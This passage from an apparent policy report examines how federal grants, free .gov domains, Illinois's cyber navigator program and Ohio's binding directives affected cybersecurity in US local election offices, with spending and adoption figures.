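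Officials in small offices don't seem to have done less because they felt safe, either. If they had, they should have been more confident about security than officials in large offices. But before the 2024 election, 75 percent of officials in the smallest jurisdictions were confident that their state's voter lists would be safe from outside interference, compared with 94 percent in the largest. This is weak evidence, because some of the gap may reflect political doubts left over from 2020.

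Lower risk is a good reason to give small offices a shorter list, but not for a town clerk to go without backups or a second login step, which take about 10 hours in the example and would help with any kind of failure. Time, awareness and lower risk probably all contribute, and the surveys don't show how much each one matters. If small offices mainly think they have little to protect, they will pass up a recommended step even when somebody else does the work, but if the fixed time it takes is what stops them, many will accept it.

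## What did federal grants change?

An office that lacks time and skill could buy some of both if it had the money. The Election Security Grants were a possible source of funding, but a county may wait years to benefit.

### From Congress to a county

The EAC divides each appropriation by formula, with a minimum amount for every state and extra for the more populous states according to their voting-age population. To draw the money, a state sends the EAC a short plan (one to three pages in 2026) and promises to add a match from its own funds. The match was 5 percent for the 2018 money and has been 20 percent since. States have two years to provide it, and four island territories are exempt. Each state decides whether to spend the money on its own systems, buy things for its counties or give them cash.

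The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service. The last column shows what each local jurisdiction would get if states kept nothing and divided the federal money equally among all 10,300.

| Year | Appropriation | State match | Equal share per local jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $380 million | 5% | $36,900 |
| 2020 | $425 million | 20% | $41,300 |
| 2022 | $75 million | 20% | $7,300 |
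| 2023 | $75 million | 20% | $7,300 |
| 2024 | $55 million | 20% | $5,300 |
| 2025 | $15 million | 20% | $1,500 |
| 2026 | $45 million | 20% | $4,400 |

With the match added, an equal share for 2026 comes to about $5,200. Matt Chase, who heads NACo, told congressional leaders in June 2026 that key-card access costs $1,500 to $5,000 a door, according to States Newsroom's *Congress weighs cuts to states’ already ‘insufficient’ election security dollars* (2026). An equal share would pay for one door at the high price or three at the low one, but not for an employee, which many middle-sized offices seem to need most.

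The formula gives small states more money per person. Most states received the minimum of $819,000 in 2026, while California received $1.93 million, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *FY2026 Election Security Award Allocation* (2026). Over all seven rounds, California received $90.1 million and Wyoming $10.1 million, although California has more than 60 times as many people. But many small offices are in large states. Texas has received $61.6 million and has 254 counties, many of them tiny. An equal split would give each Texas county about $243,000, compared with about $439,000 for each of Wyoming's 23 counties.

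States can't predict the next round of grants. Congress appropriated no grant money in 2019 or 2021. The president's budget for 2026 asked for none, but Congress provided $45 million. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut the grants to $15 million for 2027, though Congress has dropped similar cuts before. The Senate then advanced a stopgap bill to hold federal spending at current levels until December 11, 2026 (Fischler, 2026, *Spending deal freezes Trump proposal to gain power over federal grants*), which put off the decision on full-year amounts.

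### What the money bought

*Measuring the Impact of Recent Grants to Election Administrators* (Adler, Chapin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on spending. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, and Fors Marsh, a research firm, did the study with the EAC, which has an interest in showing that its grants work.

The researchers collected the financial reports, spending plans and progress reports that states filed with the EAC. They trained a machine-learning program to sort 160 state plans by topic, but it identified the main topics correctly only about 65 percent of the time, so two people checked every plan by hand. The researchers took spending by category for 2020 to 2023 from the progress reports.

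| Category | Spending, 2020 to 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $204.4 million | 33.2% |
| Voting equipment | $138.5 million | 22.5% |
| Voting processes | $132.3 million | 21.5% |
| Voter registration systems | $84.4 million | 13.7% |
| Everything else | $56.1 million | 9.1% |

These figures include the states' match. The federal part of the cybersecurity spending was $175.9 million, also about a third of the federal total. Annual spending on cybersecurity fell from $76.3 million in 2020 to $33.2 million in 2023 as the appropriations shrank.

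Of the 118 state plans that mentioned cybersecurity, 82 proposed improvements such as more secure systems, 63 proposed training exercises and 33 proposed a second login step. Only 10 set aside money for meeting security standards. Judging by the plans, the grants rarely paid anyone to work through the kind of voluntary framework that small offices find hard to use.

The published percentages imply that the number of states or territories planning to spend grant money on cybersecurity staff fell from 18 in 2018 to 11 in 2020 and five in 2022. Smaller grants probably explain some of this decline. A state that doesn't know whether it will get a grant next year also has good reason to buy equipment, which it can pay for once, rather than hire someone it may have to dismiss.

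Some of the purchases clearly addressed known weaknesses. In Cranston, Rhode Island, the election office upgraded four scanners that no longer received security updates, replaced old network equipment and began requiring staff to log in with physical security keys. After a cyberattack hit a county government during early voting in February 2020, North Carolina's state election board assembled kits of laptops, software, data connections and batteries and placed them at eight locations around the state. The kits let a county keep working for up to two days. A small county could use them without applying for a grant, choosing a product or maintaining anything itself.

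### Why money went unspent

States were slow to start spending their grants. Their annual reports for 2019 showed spending of $20.1 million, or 5.5 percent of the money authorized. By mid-June 2024, they had spent about $604 million, or 63 percent, of the $952 million they had received from the 2018 to 2023 rounds. By March 31, 2025, the total had reached $700 million, which the Election Assistance Commission puts at about 70 percent of the grants. Nevada and Ohio had spent everything, while Louisiana had spent nothing. Ohio had tied some of its grants to a binding order to county election boards.

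Spending was low, but Adler and colleagues found that states had budgeted more than 98 percent of what was left in August 2024 for planned activities. Election officials told them that unpredictable funding, the need to save for big purchases, and state legislatures had delayed spending.

Saving makes sense when one year's grant is too small to buy a system. Maine paid $1.8 million for a contract for a new voter registration system. A state on the minimum award gets $982,800 in 2026, including its match, so it would need nearly two years of that funding to pay the same price. Louisiana is saving for new voting equipment, though its grants will cover only a small part of the cost. Unspent money earns interest, which states can add to their grants.

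Maine received its grant money in 2018 but didn't sign the purchase contract until 2022, after long negotiations and approvals. Adler and colleagues cite this as an effect of irregular funding, but that explanation doesn't fit very well. Maine already had the money, and slow contracting would have held up a regular annual grant too. More predictable appropriations would help states plan, but they wouldn't speed up procurement.

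In some states, the legislature must approve the use of a federal grant even after the EAC has awarded it, so money that arrives between sessions can't be spent until lawmakers meet again. Lawmakers may have to provide matching funds, which can also cause delay. Scott Schwab, the Kansas secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that legislators had refused to approve the match after he accepted grants, and he asked not to be given any more money.

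Some slow spending is deliberate. Illinois had spent $9 million on its cyber navigators by September 2021 and kept the rest to expand the program. A state that pays salaries from a one-time grant has to make the money last, so a low spending rate can reflect careful planning and is a poor measure of success. Still, money that states hadn't spent by 2024 hadn't yet made any county safer.

### Did small offices gain as much as large ones?

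The study can't answer this question because its figures are state totals that don't separate spending by the size of the office that benefited. The closest evidence is how many plans mentioned subgrants, the money a state passes on to counties. Only 28 of the 160 plans (17.5 percent) did. The share was 25.5 percent in 2020, when the appropriation was largest, and 10 percent in 2022.

Counties could still benefit when the other states spent the money themselves. A better statewide registration database protects every county in the state, and small offices probably prefer a finished product to a grant with reporting rules. A Wisconsin state official told the researchers that local election officers couldn't have attended training without the federal funds. But when a state buys for its counties, it decides what they get.

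Most of the local examples come from large places, including Maricopa County, Los Angeles County and Philadelphia. Maricopa used its grant to move ballots from boxes under fire sprinklers to a vault with a dry fire-suppression system. Stevens County in Washington State, which is much smaller, set up a new ballot-processing site where observers could watch from a secure walkway instead of from behind a line of caution tape.

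The researchers found these examples through a Bipartisan Policy Center task force of more than 30 officials, emails in which officials described improvements the grants had made possible, and applications for EAC awards. All three methods tend to turn up successes, and every official the researchers spoke to praised the funding. Like GAO's interviews about CISA, these methods were unlikely to reach a part-time clerk who got nothing.

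The spending records also don't show whether security improved, or by how much per dollar. Adler and colleagues didn't compare scan results, break-ins or recovery times before and after the grants, or compare offices that benefited with similar ones that didn't. Some offices might have made the same purchases with state or county money. For others that seems unlikely, since a North Carolina official said the grants had paid for the first equipment of its kind that some jurisdictions ever had. The study does support the claim that federal money paid for a good deal of useful equipment, software and training.

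Local officials evidently think too little grant money reaches them. In May 2026, several dozen of them asked senators for $400 million in election security grants, with at least two-thirds going to localities.

### A program with a required local share

Congress had already tried a rule of this kind in a broader program. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, created in 2021, offered $1 billion over four years for the computer security of state and local governments, including schools, water utilities and election offices. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) managed the money and CISA reviewed the projects. States had to pass at least 80 percent to local governments, as cash or services, and use at least a quarter for rural areas.

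The conditions were much more demanding than those for election grants. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), each state had to form a planning committee, write a plan covering 16 required elements, complete a yearly self-assessment and sign up for CISA services such as vulnerability scanning. If states applied the scanning condition to the localities they funded, it may explain some of the growth in local scanning outside elections.

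By August 1, 2024, nearly two years after the program opened, the department had provided only about $172 million of the $600 million that Congress had authorized for the first two years. The money went to 33 states and territories for 839 projects. About $22 million was for upgrading equipment, $20 million for risk assessments, $15 million for training and $4 million for stronger logins. Much of the rest went to projects that combined several purposes.

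GAO gives no figure for the share of the money that reached small or rural governments. Of the seven applicants it examined closely, only two had certified that they were passing money on for the 2023 round. Four had no projects ready, so they had nothing to pass on, and Puerto Rico was exempt. GAO recorded all seven as meeting the requirement because the department allowed exceptions. A state could therefore comply with the 80 percent rule long before any town received anything.

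The matching requirement was another obstacle. A single applicant had to cover 10 percent of the cost in 2022, 20 percent in 2023, 30 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, unless the department granted a hardship waiver. Officials from six of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed reported trouble with the match. One said smaller communities struggled to take part because they couldn't pay their share, while larger ones could. Eight of the nine also had difficulty with the application, partly because of staff turnover and inexperience. These were state-level offices with people assigned to grants, so a town applying alone would presumably find it harder. Nine interviews can't represent the whole country, but they suggest that reserving money for rural places doesn't help those that can't afford the match.

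At a House hearing in April 2025, Kevin Kramer, a Louisville councilman speaking for the National League of Cities, argued that cities able to manage grants should apply directly to the federal government rather than through their states, according to Government Technology. Utah's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, said the program had helped states and local governments work together, so states could help counties and towns install new tools and train staff. Both could be right, since going through the state slows down a city that has its own security team but gives a small town help from a team it couldn't hire.

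The program has had no new money since its final round, which offered $91.7 million for 2025. Its legal authority lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, 2026, without funding another round. In November 2025 the House passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew the program through 2033 but contains no funding, and the bill stalled in the Senate. A coalition of state and local associations asked senators in June 2026 for $300 million for one year, as Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*. State technology leaders were still asking Congress to renew the program in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

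Some projects can continue after appropriations end, because recipients of the 2025 round have 48 months to spend their money. After that, the software licenses and monitoring will need other funding. Officials from seven of the nine states and territories GAO interviewed worried about this, and one said that smaller municipalities may have to choose between cybersecurity and paving roads.

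## What happened when one recommended step became free, and in some states compulsory?

Grant records can't show what offices would do if a recommended step were free or required by their state. One such step, moving an office's website and email to a .gov address, has become free and, in some states, compulsory. Adoption is also easy to count because anyone can check an office's web address.

### What a .gov address protects against

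Anyone can buy an address ending in .com or .org, so a stranger can copy a county's election page and post the wrong polling hours. Only verified US government organizations can get a .gov address. In 2020 the FBI found several look-alike addresses, two of them probably meant for people seeking Pennsylvania's election site, according to CISA's *The .gov Domain* (2024). After Pennsylvania moved its site to .gov, the FBI still saw copies of the old site, along with addresses that sent visitors to retailers' pages. Moving to .gov therefore doesn't prevent fakes, but it helps voters who check the address recognize the real site.

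A .gov address brings some protection automatically. CISA requires a second login step on every account that controls a .gov address, and browsers will open new .gov sites only over an encrypted connection. Clerks get both even if they would never have set them up. But an office with a .gov address can still run outdated software, and it has to set up protection against forged email separately.

### Why an office may put it off

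CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that each application takes 20 minutes, which works out to less than $18 of staff time, but applying only gets the office a domain name.

*Challenges for Local Governments* (2026), a paper from Ohio's state cybersecurity program, CyberOhio, sets out the rest of the work in a ten-step plan. The office lists its email accounts, web pages and connected services, such as payment portals. It moves old messages and calendars, rebuilds online forms, redirects old links, reprints letterhead and tells the public. Local governments fear moving email most, because they can't do without it and a mistake could interrupt daily business. CyberOhio found that uncertainty about email often delays the whole move.

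The time needed to move to a .gov domain varies widely. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a legislative body, contacted several organizations in the state that had recently moved. Its *Dot-Gov Domains* (2026) reports that they generally found the process tedious but worthwhile, and that one took 12 months. One town, whose email ran on Microsoft 365, found the switch cheap and effortless. Printing new materials, telling residents, and connecting other systems took more money or effort.

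In Route Fifty's *Elections offices slowly turn to .gov domain in the fight against misinformation*, William Adler of the Bipartisan Policy Center described a similar range of experiences among election officials. Some had finished the move to .gov in a couple of weeks with a contractor's help. Others had no staff for it, or ran a page within the county's website and needed the county executive to make the change. He hadn't met an election official who thought .gov was a bad idea, so disagreement with the advice explains little of the delay.

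Election schedules also delay the switch to .gov. A new web address shortly before an election can confuse voters, and in StateScoop's *Election offices are slowly adopting .gov domains, report finds*, Adler advised offices in 2024 to wait until they had certified the November results. The advice is sensible, but an office that holds several elections a year has few quiet months in which to follow it.

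Small towns may need grants and technically skilled staff to improve their security. When Susan Schoonover became clerk of Lac du Flambeau, a Wisconsin town of 3,500 people, about four years ago, the town had no official website and its staff used ordinary email accounts. The town got a grant to move its email. Schoonover, a programmer, built the website and persuaded the town board to keep paying for security while property tax revenue shrank. Few towns can count on hiring a clerk with those skills. Shur (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Wisconsin jurisdictions not using cybersecurity best practices* that about a third of the state's clerks still used Gmail, Yahoo or another consumer service for election business, all of them in small municipalities.

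### What dropping the fee did

From 2017 to 2021 a .gov address cost $400 a year, compared with about $12 for a .org or .us address, according to CISA's *Operational and Contractual Transition of the .gov Internet Program* (2021). The General Services Administration ran the program until April 26, 2021. CISA then took over and removed the fee.

In StateScoop's *Locals’ .gov adoption is getting better, but still slow*, Steve Nichols, a former chief technology officer for Georgia, compared old versions of the government's public list of .gov addresses to see how quickly cities and counties were registering. New registrations averaged 32 a month in the last year of the fee and 88 a month under CISA.

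Yet by 2022 cities and counties had only 5,287 addresses. Nichols divided that by 22,637 potential users (3,143 counties and 19,494 incorporated cities) and got 23 percent. The true share was probably a little lower, since a city can hold more than one address and his count of potential users leaves out many northeastern townships.

That left 17,350 to go. At 88 a month, full adoption would take about 197 months, or more than 16 years. At the old rate of 32 a month, it would have taken 45 years. Nichols also made a more hopeful projection, which assumed the total would keep growing by the same percentage each year. It had grown roughly 26 percent in the previous year, and at that pace every city and county would have an address in a little over six years.

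Election websites give a rough check on the two projections. In 2022 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, and researchers at Georgetown University examined 7,010 election websites and found 1,747 (25 percent) on .gov, as Government Technology reported. The Bipartisan Policy Center put the share at 31 percent in 2024. Growth of 26 percent a year would have raised it to about 40 percent. The share instead rose about three percentage points a year, and at that rate the remaining sites would need another 23 years to move. Many election pages belong to a county's website, so election sites overlap with the sites in the projections but are not the same group. Still, the slower projection fits the election sites much better.

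Other counts cover different groups, so their percentages are easy to confuse. Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, found in late 2024 that 57 percent of counties were not using .gov. *Continued Adoption of DotGov Domain is Essential* (2024), from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), gives a far lower figure for local governments as a whole.

| Group | Date | Share using .gov |
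|---|---|---|
| State and territorial election offices | 2024 | 93% (52 of 56) |
| Counties | 2024 | 43% |
| Election office websites | 2024 | 31% |
| Election office websites | 2022 | 25% (1,747 of 7,010) |
| Cities and counties | 2022 | 23% (5,287 of 22,637) |
| All local governments | 2024 | Under 10% |

In the 2024 rows, the share is lower for groups that include more small bodies. The election figures also leave out offices that have no website. Dividing the 1,747 sites by all 10,300 election jurisdictions gives a 2022 share of 17 percent. CISA publishes no rate for local election offices, because its registration data doesn't separate their websites from those of other local offices.

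Removing the $400 annual fee clearly helped. It nearly tripled the pace of adoption, at a cost to the federal government that must be small compared with the grants. But the fee was never most of the expense of moving to .gov. In 2024 CyberOhio received 58 applications from local governments for help with the move and set aside more than $330,000. That is about $5,700 per application, enough to cover the old fee for 14 years.

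### What state requirements did

Ohio required its county election boards to move their websites to .gov as part of a wider, binding security order from a state official. In 2020, 77 of Ohio's 88 county election sites (88 percent) used .gov, compared with about 20 percent nationally.

Ohio's counties did this while a .gov address still cost $400 a year. By late 2024, more than three years after CISA dropped the fee, the share of counties nationally was about half of what Ohio had reached in 2020. The two national figures come from separate counts, which may not have classified every site in the same way, but differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

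Minnesota's requirement has started less smoothly. Its 2024 law gave every county, and each municipality that administers absentee voting, until June 1, 2026, to use .gov for its website. While the state senate was considering the bill, Hassel and Lightfoot (2024) wrote to the elections committee for the League of Minnesota Cities, which represents city governments. They counted 51 cities that ran absentee voting without a .gov address, most with fewer than 5,000 people, and warned that such cities often had to pay a contractor to make the move. They asked the committee to accept cities that had started but not finished the move by the deadline.

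The committee agreed, according to League of Minnesota Cities' *Absentee Balloting Cities Could Be Required to Transition to Government Web Domain* (2024). The final text, Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Website Domain Requirement for Certain Counties, Cities, and Towns* (2024), gives a municipality that had applied by June 2026 until June 1, 2028, to finish. A city could therefore meet the first deadline by filling in a 20-minute form. Any compliance figure for 2026 would mix sign-ups with completed moves, so the 2028 figure will be the better test. The law also lets cities pay for the work from a state election fund, according to League of Minnesota Cities' *Focus on New Laws*.

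On February 17, 2026, three and a half months before the deadline, CISA announced that it would not process new requests because its federal funding had lapsed. The deadline didn't move, as the League of Minnesota Cities' *Deadline Approaching* warned. Cities that hadn't yet applied could do little but plan and wait for the process to reopen. The funding dispute was still restricting CISA's outreach in mid-April, according to Nextgov's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026). By August the notice no longer appeared on CISA's *Gov for election offices* page. Neither the state nor the League seems to have published how many of the 51 cities applied in time.

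CISA had also paused requests from late 2023 until January 2024 while it changed its registration system, as GCN (2023) reported. States that make a free federal service compulsory can't ensure that it stays open.

The Revised Code of Washington gives each county auditor until July 1, 2027, to adopt .gov for election systems and websites. It also requires auditors to separate election computers from the rest of the county's network. The secretary of state may extend the deadline for that separation, but the law provides no extension for .gov, presumably because legislators thought changing an address would be easier.

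JCOTS lists similar laws in Arkansas, California, Connecticut, New York and Utah. Arkansas and New York set different terms for smaller localities, and New York requires a .gov website even from municipalities that had no website before. Virginia has yet to pass its own bill, which would put the state technology agency in charge of enforcement. Participants in the JCOTS discussions pointed out that the agency lacked the capacity for this. JCOTS recommended finding an enforcer, adding money for small localities, and requiring organizations that don't comply to report each year on what compliance would cost.

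### Could something else explain the growth?

Publicity is one possible explanation for the faster adoption. CISA's *Leveraging the .gov Top-level Domain* (2019) recommended that state and local election officials move to .gov two years before the fee ended, so advice alone hadn't produced the later pace. But Congress also gave CISA the job of increasing adoption when it took over .gov, so extra promotion and the price cut came at the same time. Nichols credits the end of the fee, and the timing supports him, but his monthly counts can't separate its effect from that of the promotion.

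Growing concern about fake sites probably also contributed, especially after generative AI made it easier to copy a website convincingly. But it is a weaker explanation for the jump in 2021. The last year of the fee included the 2020 presidential election, when the FBI was already finding look-alike sites, yet registrations averaged only 32 a month that year.

The fee ended everywhere at once, so its removal can't explain why some states moved much faster than others. Between September 2020 and Nichols's count in 2022, city and county .gov addresses increased by 45 percent nationally, but by 279 percent in Nebraska and 260 percent in Wisconsin. Nichols didn't investigate why, and large percentage increases are easier to reach in states that start with very few addresses. State help is a plausible reason. In 2020 Wisconsin's election commission was promoting .gov, and the state offered money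 and technical support for a related step, encrypting websites, according to WPR's *Many Wisconsin County Websites Don’t Use 2 Common Security Standards*.

The same problem affects Ohio's result. The state tied grants to its directive, so counties had both money and an obligation, and no comparable state issued an order without funds. Ohio's boards also serve whole counties, many of them far larger than a Wisconsin town. The Ohio record is good evidence that a funded order can get nearly all of a state's county offices to comply quickly, but it doesn't show that an unfunded order would get a part-time town clerk to do so.

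NASCIO (2025) proposed a middle course between offering .gov domains and requiring them. The federal government would give cybersecurity grants only to local governments that agree to move to .gov, and would let them spend homeland security grants on costs such as telling the public about the change. But the grant condition would have no effect on offices that never apply, or in years when Congress provides no money.

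### A step that an office takes once

Moving to .gov is far more work than signing up for CISA's vulnerability scanning, yet more election offices seem to have done it. About 2,200 of 7,000 websites (31 percent) use .gov, equivalent to 21 percent of all election jurisdictions, while at most about 12 percent have signed up for scanning. The comparison somewhat favors .gov, because local governments have been able to get these addresses for about 20 years.

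Part of the difference is probably that moving to a new address is a one-time job, while scanning brings new work every week. An office can hire a contractor for the move, pay with a single grant and schedule it for a quiet month. The address keeps working even if the clerk who arranged it retires.

The move still requires a little upkeep. CISA advises offices to keep their old addresses permanently, so that nobody else can buy one and receive the visitors and email that still go there. Renewing a .org address costs about $12 a year, and someone has to make sure the renewal goes through. A state order to install software updates every month would be much harder for counties to sustain, and the state couldn't check compliance by looking at a county's web address.

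## What did visiting experts and state orders achieve?

Illinois and Ohio each tried to get every local election office in the state to do ongoing work such as installing updates, testing backups and training new staff. Illinois hired cyber navigators, security specialists who visit local offices, assess them and help them make changes. Ohio issued a directive, a binding order that gave county election boards a list of steps and a deadline.

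### How the Illinois program worked

Illinois has 108 local election authorities, most of them county clerks. Ford, the chief information security officer at the state's technology department, said that Cook County has more than 5 million residents, while the four smallest counties have fewer than 5,000 each.

In March 2018 Illinois received $13.2 million in federal grant money, and in June the state passed a law reserving at least half of the money for a navigator program. It hired nine navigators. Eight work in pairs, and the ninth coordinates them. Each pair serves about 27 election offices in one of four zones. In 2019 CISA had 24 cybersecurity advisors, or one for about every 430 election offices in the country.

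To join, an office had to meet the conditions in the Illinois State Board of Elections' *Participation in Cyber Navigator Program*. It had to connect to the Illinois Century Network, or agree to do so as soon as it could. This state-run network, which technicians monitor around the clock, carries registration data between the office and the state without using the public internet. The office also had to register with EI-ISAC, share information about security problems with the state, have at least one person complete security training every year, and let the navigators assess its risks.

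The navigators compared the office's practices with those in the Center for Internet Security's handbook, which many small offices would struggle to apply alone, and then suggested changes suited to that office. Reading the guidance and listing the office's systems took 14 of the 40 hours of security work in the earlier example. A navigator can do much of this work, though someone in the office still has to answer questions.

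Offices received money after the assessment. Each office sent the state an itemized list of what it wanted to buy, and program staff checked that the purchases would improve security. An office could get $10,000 plus an amount based on its voting-age population. Offices couldn't use the money for voting machines. They bought firewalls, off-site backups and newer versions of Windows, among other things.

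Two more employees handled information, one at the elections board and the other at a state police intelligence center. They sent technical bulletins to IT staff and election news to clerks, which avoided the federal mistake of sending warnings to people who couldn't use them. They also asked every office which vendors and equipment it used, so after an attack on one office, they could look up the others that had the same product.

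### Was joining voluntary?

No law ordered election offices to join the Illinois program, but the statute behind it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Cyber security efforts*, prohibits the State Board of Elections from giving federal election grants to any authority that stays out. To get a share of the 2018 money, an office had to certify that it was taking part by March 15, 2019. The program was therefore voluntary only in a narrow sense, although the board called it "100% volunteer based" in its application for an EAC award and Ford described it as all-volunteer.

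Steven Sandvoss, the board's executive director, told Congress in October 2019 that offices had to participate to receive any of the grant money (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Preparing for 2020*, 2020). An office could therefore refuse only if it could do without the grant. The $10,000 minimum came to more than $2 per resident in each of the four smallest counties and less than a fifth of a cent per resident in Cook County. The condition probably put the most pressure on offices with the least capacity.

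Offices had reasons to join besides money. Ford wrote that the board sent people to zone meetings, county boards, election offices and conventions to explain the program, and that some offices took longer to join than others. CISA, by contrast, had relied heavily on conferences. Hackers had also broken into Illinois's registration database, so its clerks had an unusually good reason to accept help.

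### What changed in Illinois offices

By October 2019 all 108 authorities had joined and the navigators had finished a first round of assessments. Carrying out the recommendations took longer. Robin O'Connor, the clerk of Lake County, told the same hearing that her county's IT department had made some of the recommended changes and was working on the rest. The county's registration system was not yet on the state network. Lake County has about 700,000 residents and its own IT security officer, so an office run by a part-time clerk may well have been further behind.

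Spending was slow too. Sandvoss said the board had released $2.9 million to local offices, but the Illinois State Board of Elections' *Federal Financial Report* for the year to September 2019 lists only $648,293 in local grants, or about $6,000 per office. The navigators, who could explain what to buy, cost more than these grants that year, at $1.1 million or roughly $10,300 per office.

The best figure on implementation comes from the board's award submission, written after the 2020 election cycle had begun. By then, 74 of the 108 offices (69 percent) had installed a state-funded program that monitors computers for signs of attack, on more than 2,500 machines in total. The other 34 may have already had similar software, been waiting for the state's program, or not wanted it. The figure covers only this one step, for which the state had chosen the product.

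The board also wrote that its upgrades had caught hundreds of attacks, some of which "would surely have been successful" otherwise. Nobody can check this, because Illinois didn't track local security incidents before August 2018 and there are no earlier numbers for comparison. Morgan (2019), in *For Illinois elections officials, no new news is good news*, reported that no local office had told the state of a security problem in the two election cycles since the 2016 breach. Much of that period came before the navigators started work, so their work can't explain the lack of reports.

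Elizabeth Howard of the Brennan Center praised the program at the hearing as a model for other states, but she noted that Illinois had committed all of its 2018 grant to cybersecurity. That left none of the grant to replace voting machines, most of which were at least 15 years old.

In 2022 the Illinois State Board of Elections began moving its local grants from security to making polling places accessible to voters with disabilities. The board explained in its *HAVA Election Security Grants Revised Program Narrative and Budget Submission* that offices had made the security upgrades they needed, and that most now paid for internet service and similar costs from their own budgets. If so, this is a rare case of offices continuing to pay for something after the grant that introduced it had ended. But the board gave no number, and it had an interest in showing that its program had worked.

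From July 2022 the local grants were for accessibility only, according to the Illinois State Board of Elections' *Federal Financial Report* for that year, although the board planned to keep a small security fund for emergencies. An office that wanted to follow an expensive recommendation from a navigator would usually have had to find the money itself. The navigators stayed, and according to the Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Navigator Program*, the state has since taken over their pay and is extending their work to other local governments. They therefore depend less on Congress than most of the help that election offices have received since 2017.

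### Ohio's 34 requirements

Ohio's secretary of state can issue directives to county election boards under the Ohio Revised Code's *Instructions regarding conduct of elections* (2012). On June 11, 2019, Secretary of State Frank LaRose ordered all 88 boards to complete 34 requirements by January 31, 2020, an average of about a week per requirement. The order built on a statewide review from the previous year, according to AP's *Ohio elections chief orders counties to upgrade security*.

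The local station WKTN reported the order's main requirements. Each board had to install a sensor that monitors its network for known threats, and start using a state-supplied system that records activity on its computers and a tool that detects forged email. It also had to train its staff every year and run criminal background checks on permanent staff and on contractors with sensitive jobs. Three counties had volunteered to try the requirements before the order came out.

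By July 19, 2019, each board also had to ask the Department of Homeland Security for four services, including an on-site risk assessment and a remote penetration test. The federal government couldn't have met that demand quickly. Even if Ohio had received every on-site assessment and remote test that CISA provided to local offices nationwide in 2018 and most of 2019, at least 68 boards would still have been waiting for an assessment and 44 for a test. A board could presumably meet this requirement just by making the requests. LaRose's office later allowed for the wait in its 2023 order, which told boards to enroll in these services when an invitation arrived.

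The Business Journal's *How Secure Are Ohio Elections Boards?* reports that Joyce Kale-Pesta, who directed the Mahoning County board in Youngstown, spent the whole summer on security instead of preparing for the next election. Her binder of instructions was about five inches thick. Her county's capable IT team did much of the work, but she thought smaller counties might find the order difficult. In neighboring Trumbull County, the data processing department had already met many of the requirements.

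LaRose's office held daily webinars for boards, phoned them for daily updates and made dozens of site visits. Each county could draw $50,000, and any money small counties didn't use went into a pool for larger ones. The state put the total at $12.8 million, its entire 2018 federal grant plus the state's match.

A few days after the deadline, the Galion Inquirer reported that 80 boards (91 percent) were fully compliant, seven had minor work left, and Van Wert County was non-compliant. LaRose said compliance was not "optional" and promised "intensive help" to any county that had fallen behind and consequences for any that had dragged its feet.

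The state's report card also gave the counties 100 percent for secure website and email domains, although only 77 of the 88 county election sites used .gov that year. Both figures can be right because the order also accepted .us addresses, so "compliant" was sometimes a looser standard than it sounds.

### Did the counties keep it up?

LaRose has issued six more security directives since the first, including one in 2022 that required counties to stay in EI-ISAC. The table lists the ones whose funding and at least some requirements are known.

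| Year | Some of the requirements | Money for each county |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sensors, activity logs, background checks, training | $50,000 |
| 2020 | Use of a service that blocks malicious websites | $25,000 planned |
| 2023 | Weekly scans, with serious flaws fixed in 15 days and others in 30 | Up to $10,000 on request |
| 2025 | Monthly checklists and a security audit of each county | $10,000, if the state provided it |
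| 2026 | A review of past compliance and an audit of plans for responding to an attack | $10,000 |

The first order was mostly about installing things. The later ones require work every week or month, which is harder to sustain and check. The Ohio Secretary of State's *Directive 2023-16* (2023) requires boards to keep proof of their scans and repairs for a year, rehearse their response to an attack annually, and test their backups.

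The state checks boards in two ways, the first of which is a security audit led by LaRose's own cybersecurity team. The Ohio Secretary of State (2026) gave counties until August 31, 2026, to fix the problems found in that year's audit. The announcement doesn't include a count of boards that had met the earlier orders, so there is no later figure to compare with the 80 of 88 from 2020.

The second is the yearly financial audit of each county, which now includes questions about the election board. It is more independent but much less thorough. Under the Ohio Auditor of State's *County Board of Election Procedures* (2026), auditors ask whether the board keeps a list of its voting equipment, stores its access logs for 90 days and trains its staff. They don't have to watch staff carry out the procedures, and the audit steps don't cover the 15-day and 30-day limits on repairs. Auditors must give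 two weeks' notice of a visit, and may send a written comment to a board that falls short. They can catch a board that has no policy, but would probably miss one that has a policy and doesn't follow it.

The auditors ask even less on training, because the secretary of state's office already provides it to 66 of the 88 boards. Those counties no longer have to find their own course.

### Comparing the two designs

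The budget figures in the table below come from the plans the two states filed with the EAC. They cover the 2018, 2020 and 2022 grants for both states, plus the 2023 grant for Ohio.

| | Illinois | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Local offices | 108 | 88 |
| What an office had to do | Connect to the network, register, train one person and accept an assessment | Complete 34 requirements in under eight months |
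| Cost of refusing | No federal election grants | Breach of a binding order |
| First cash offer | $10,000 plus an amount based on population | $50,000, with a pool for large counties |
| Federal grants budgeted for security, per office | About $163,000 | About $294,000 |
| First reported result | All 108 joined, and navigators assessed them all | 80 boards complied, seven nearly did and one did not |

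Ohio's 91 percent is better evidence of implementation than Illinois's 100 percent, even though the office that issued Ohio's order also did the counting. An Illinois office counted as a success once it had signed up and accepted an assessment, while an Ohio board had to make the listed changes or at least request the services.

Ohio also budgeted about 80 percent more per office, and its extra round of grants explains only a little of the difference. Nearly two-thirds of Ohio's security budget was for contracts for services such as sensors and monitoring, according to the plan the Ohio Secretary of State filed for 2023. A county using these services didn't have to choose a product or negotiate with a vendor.

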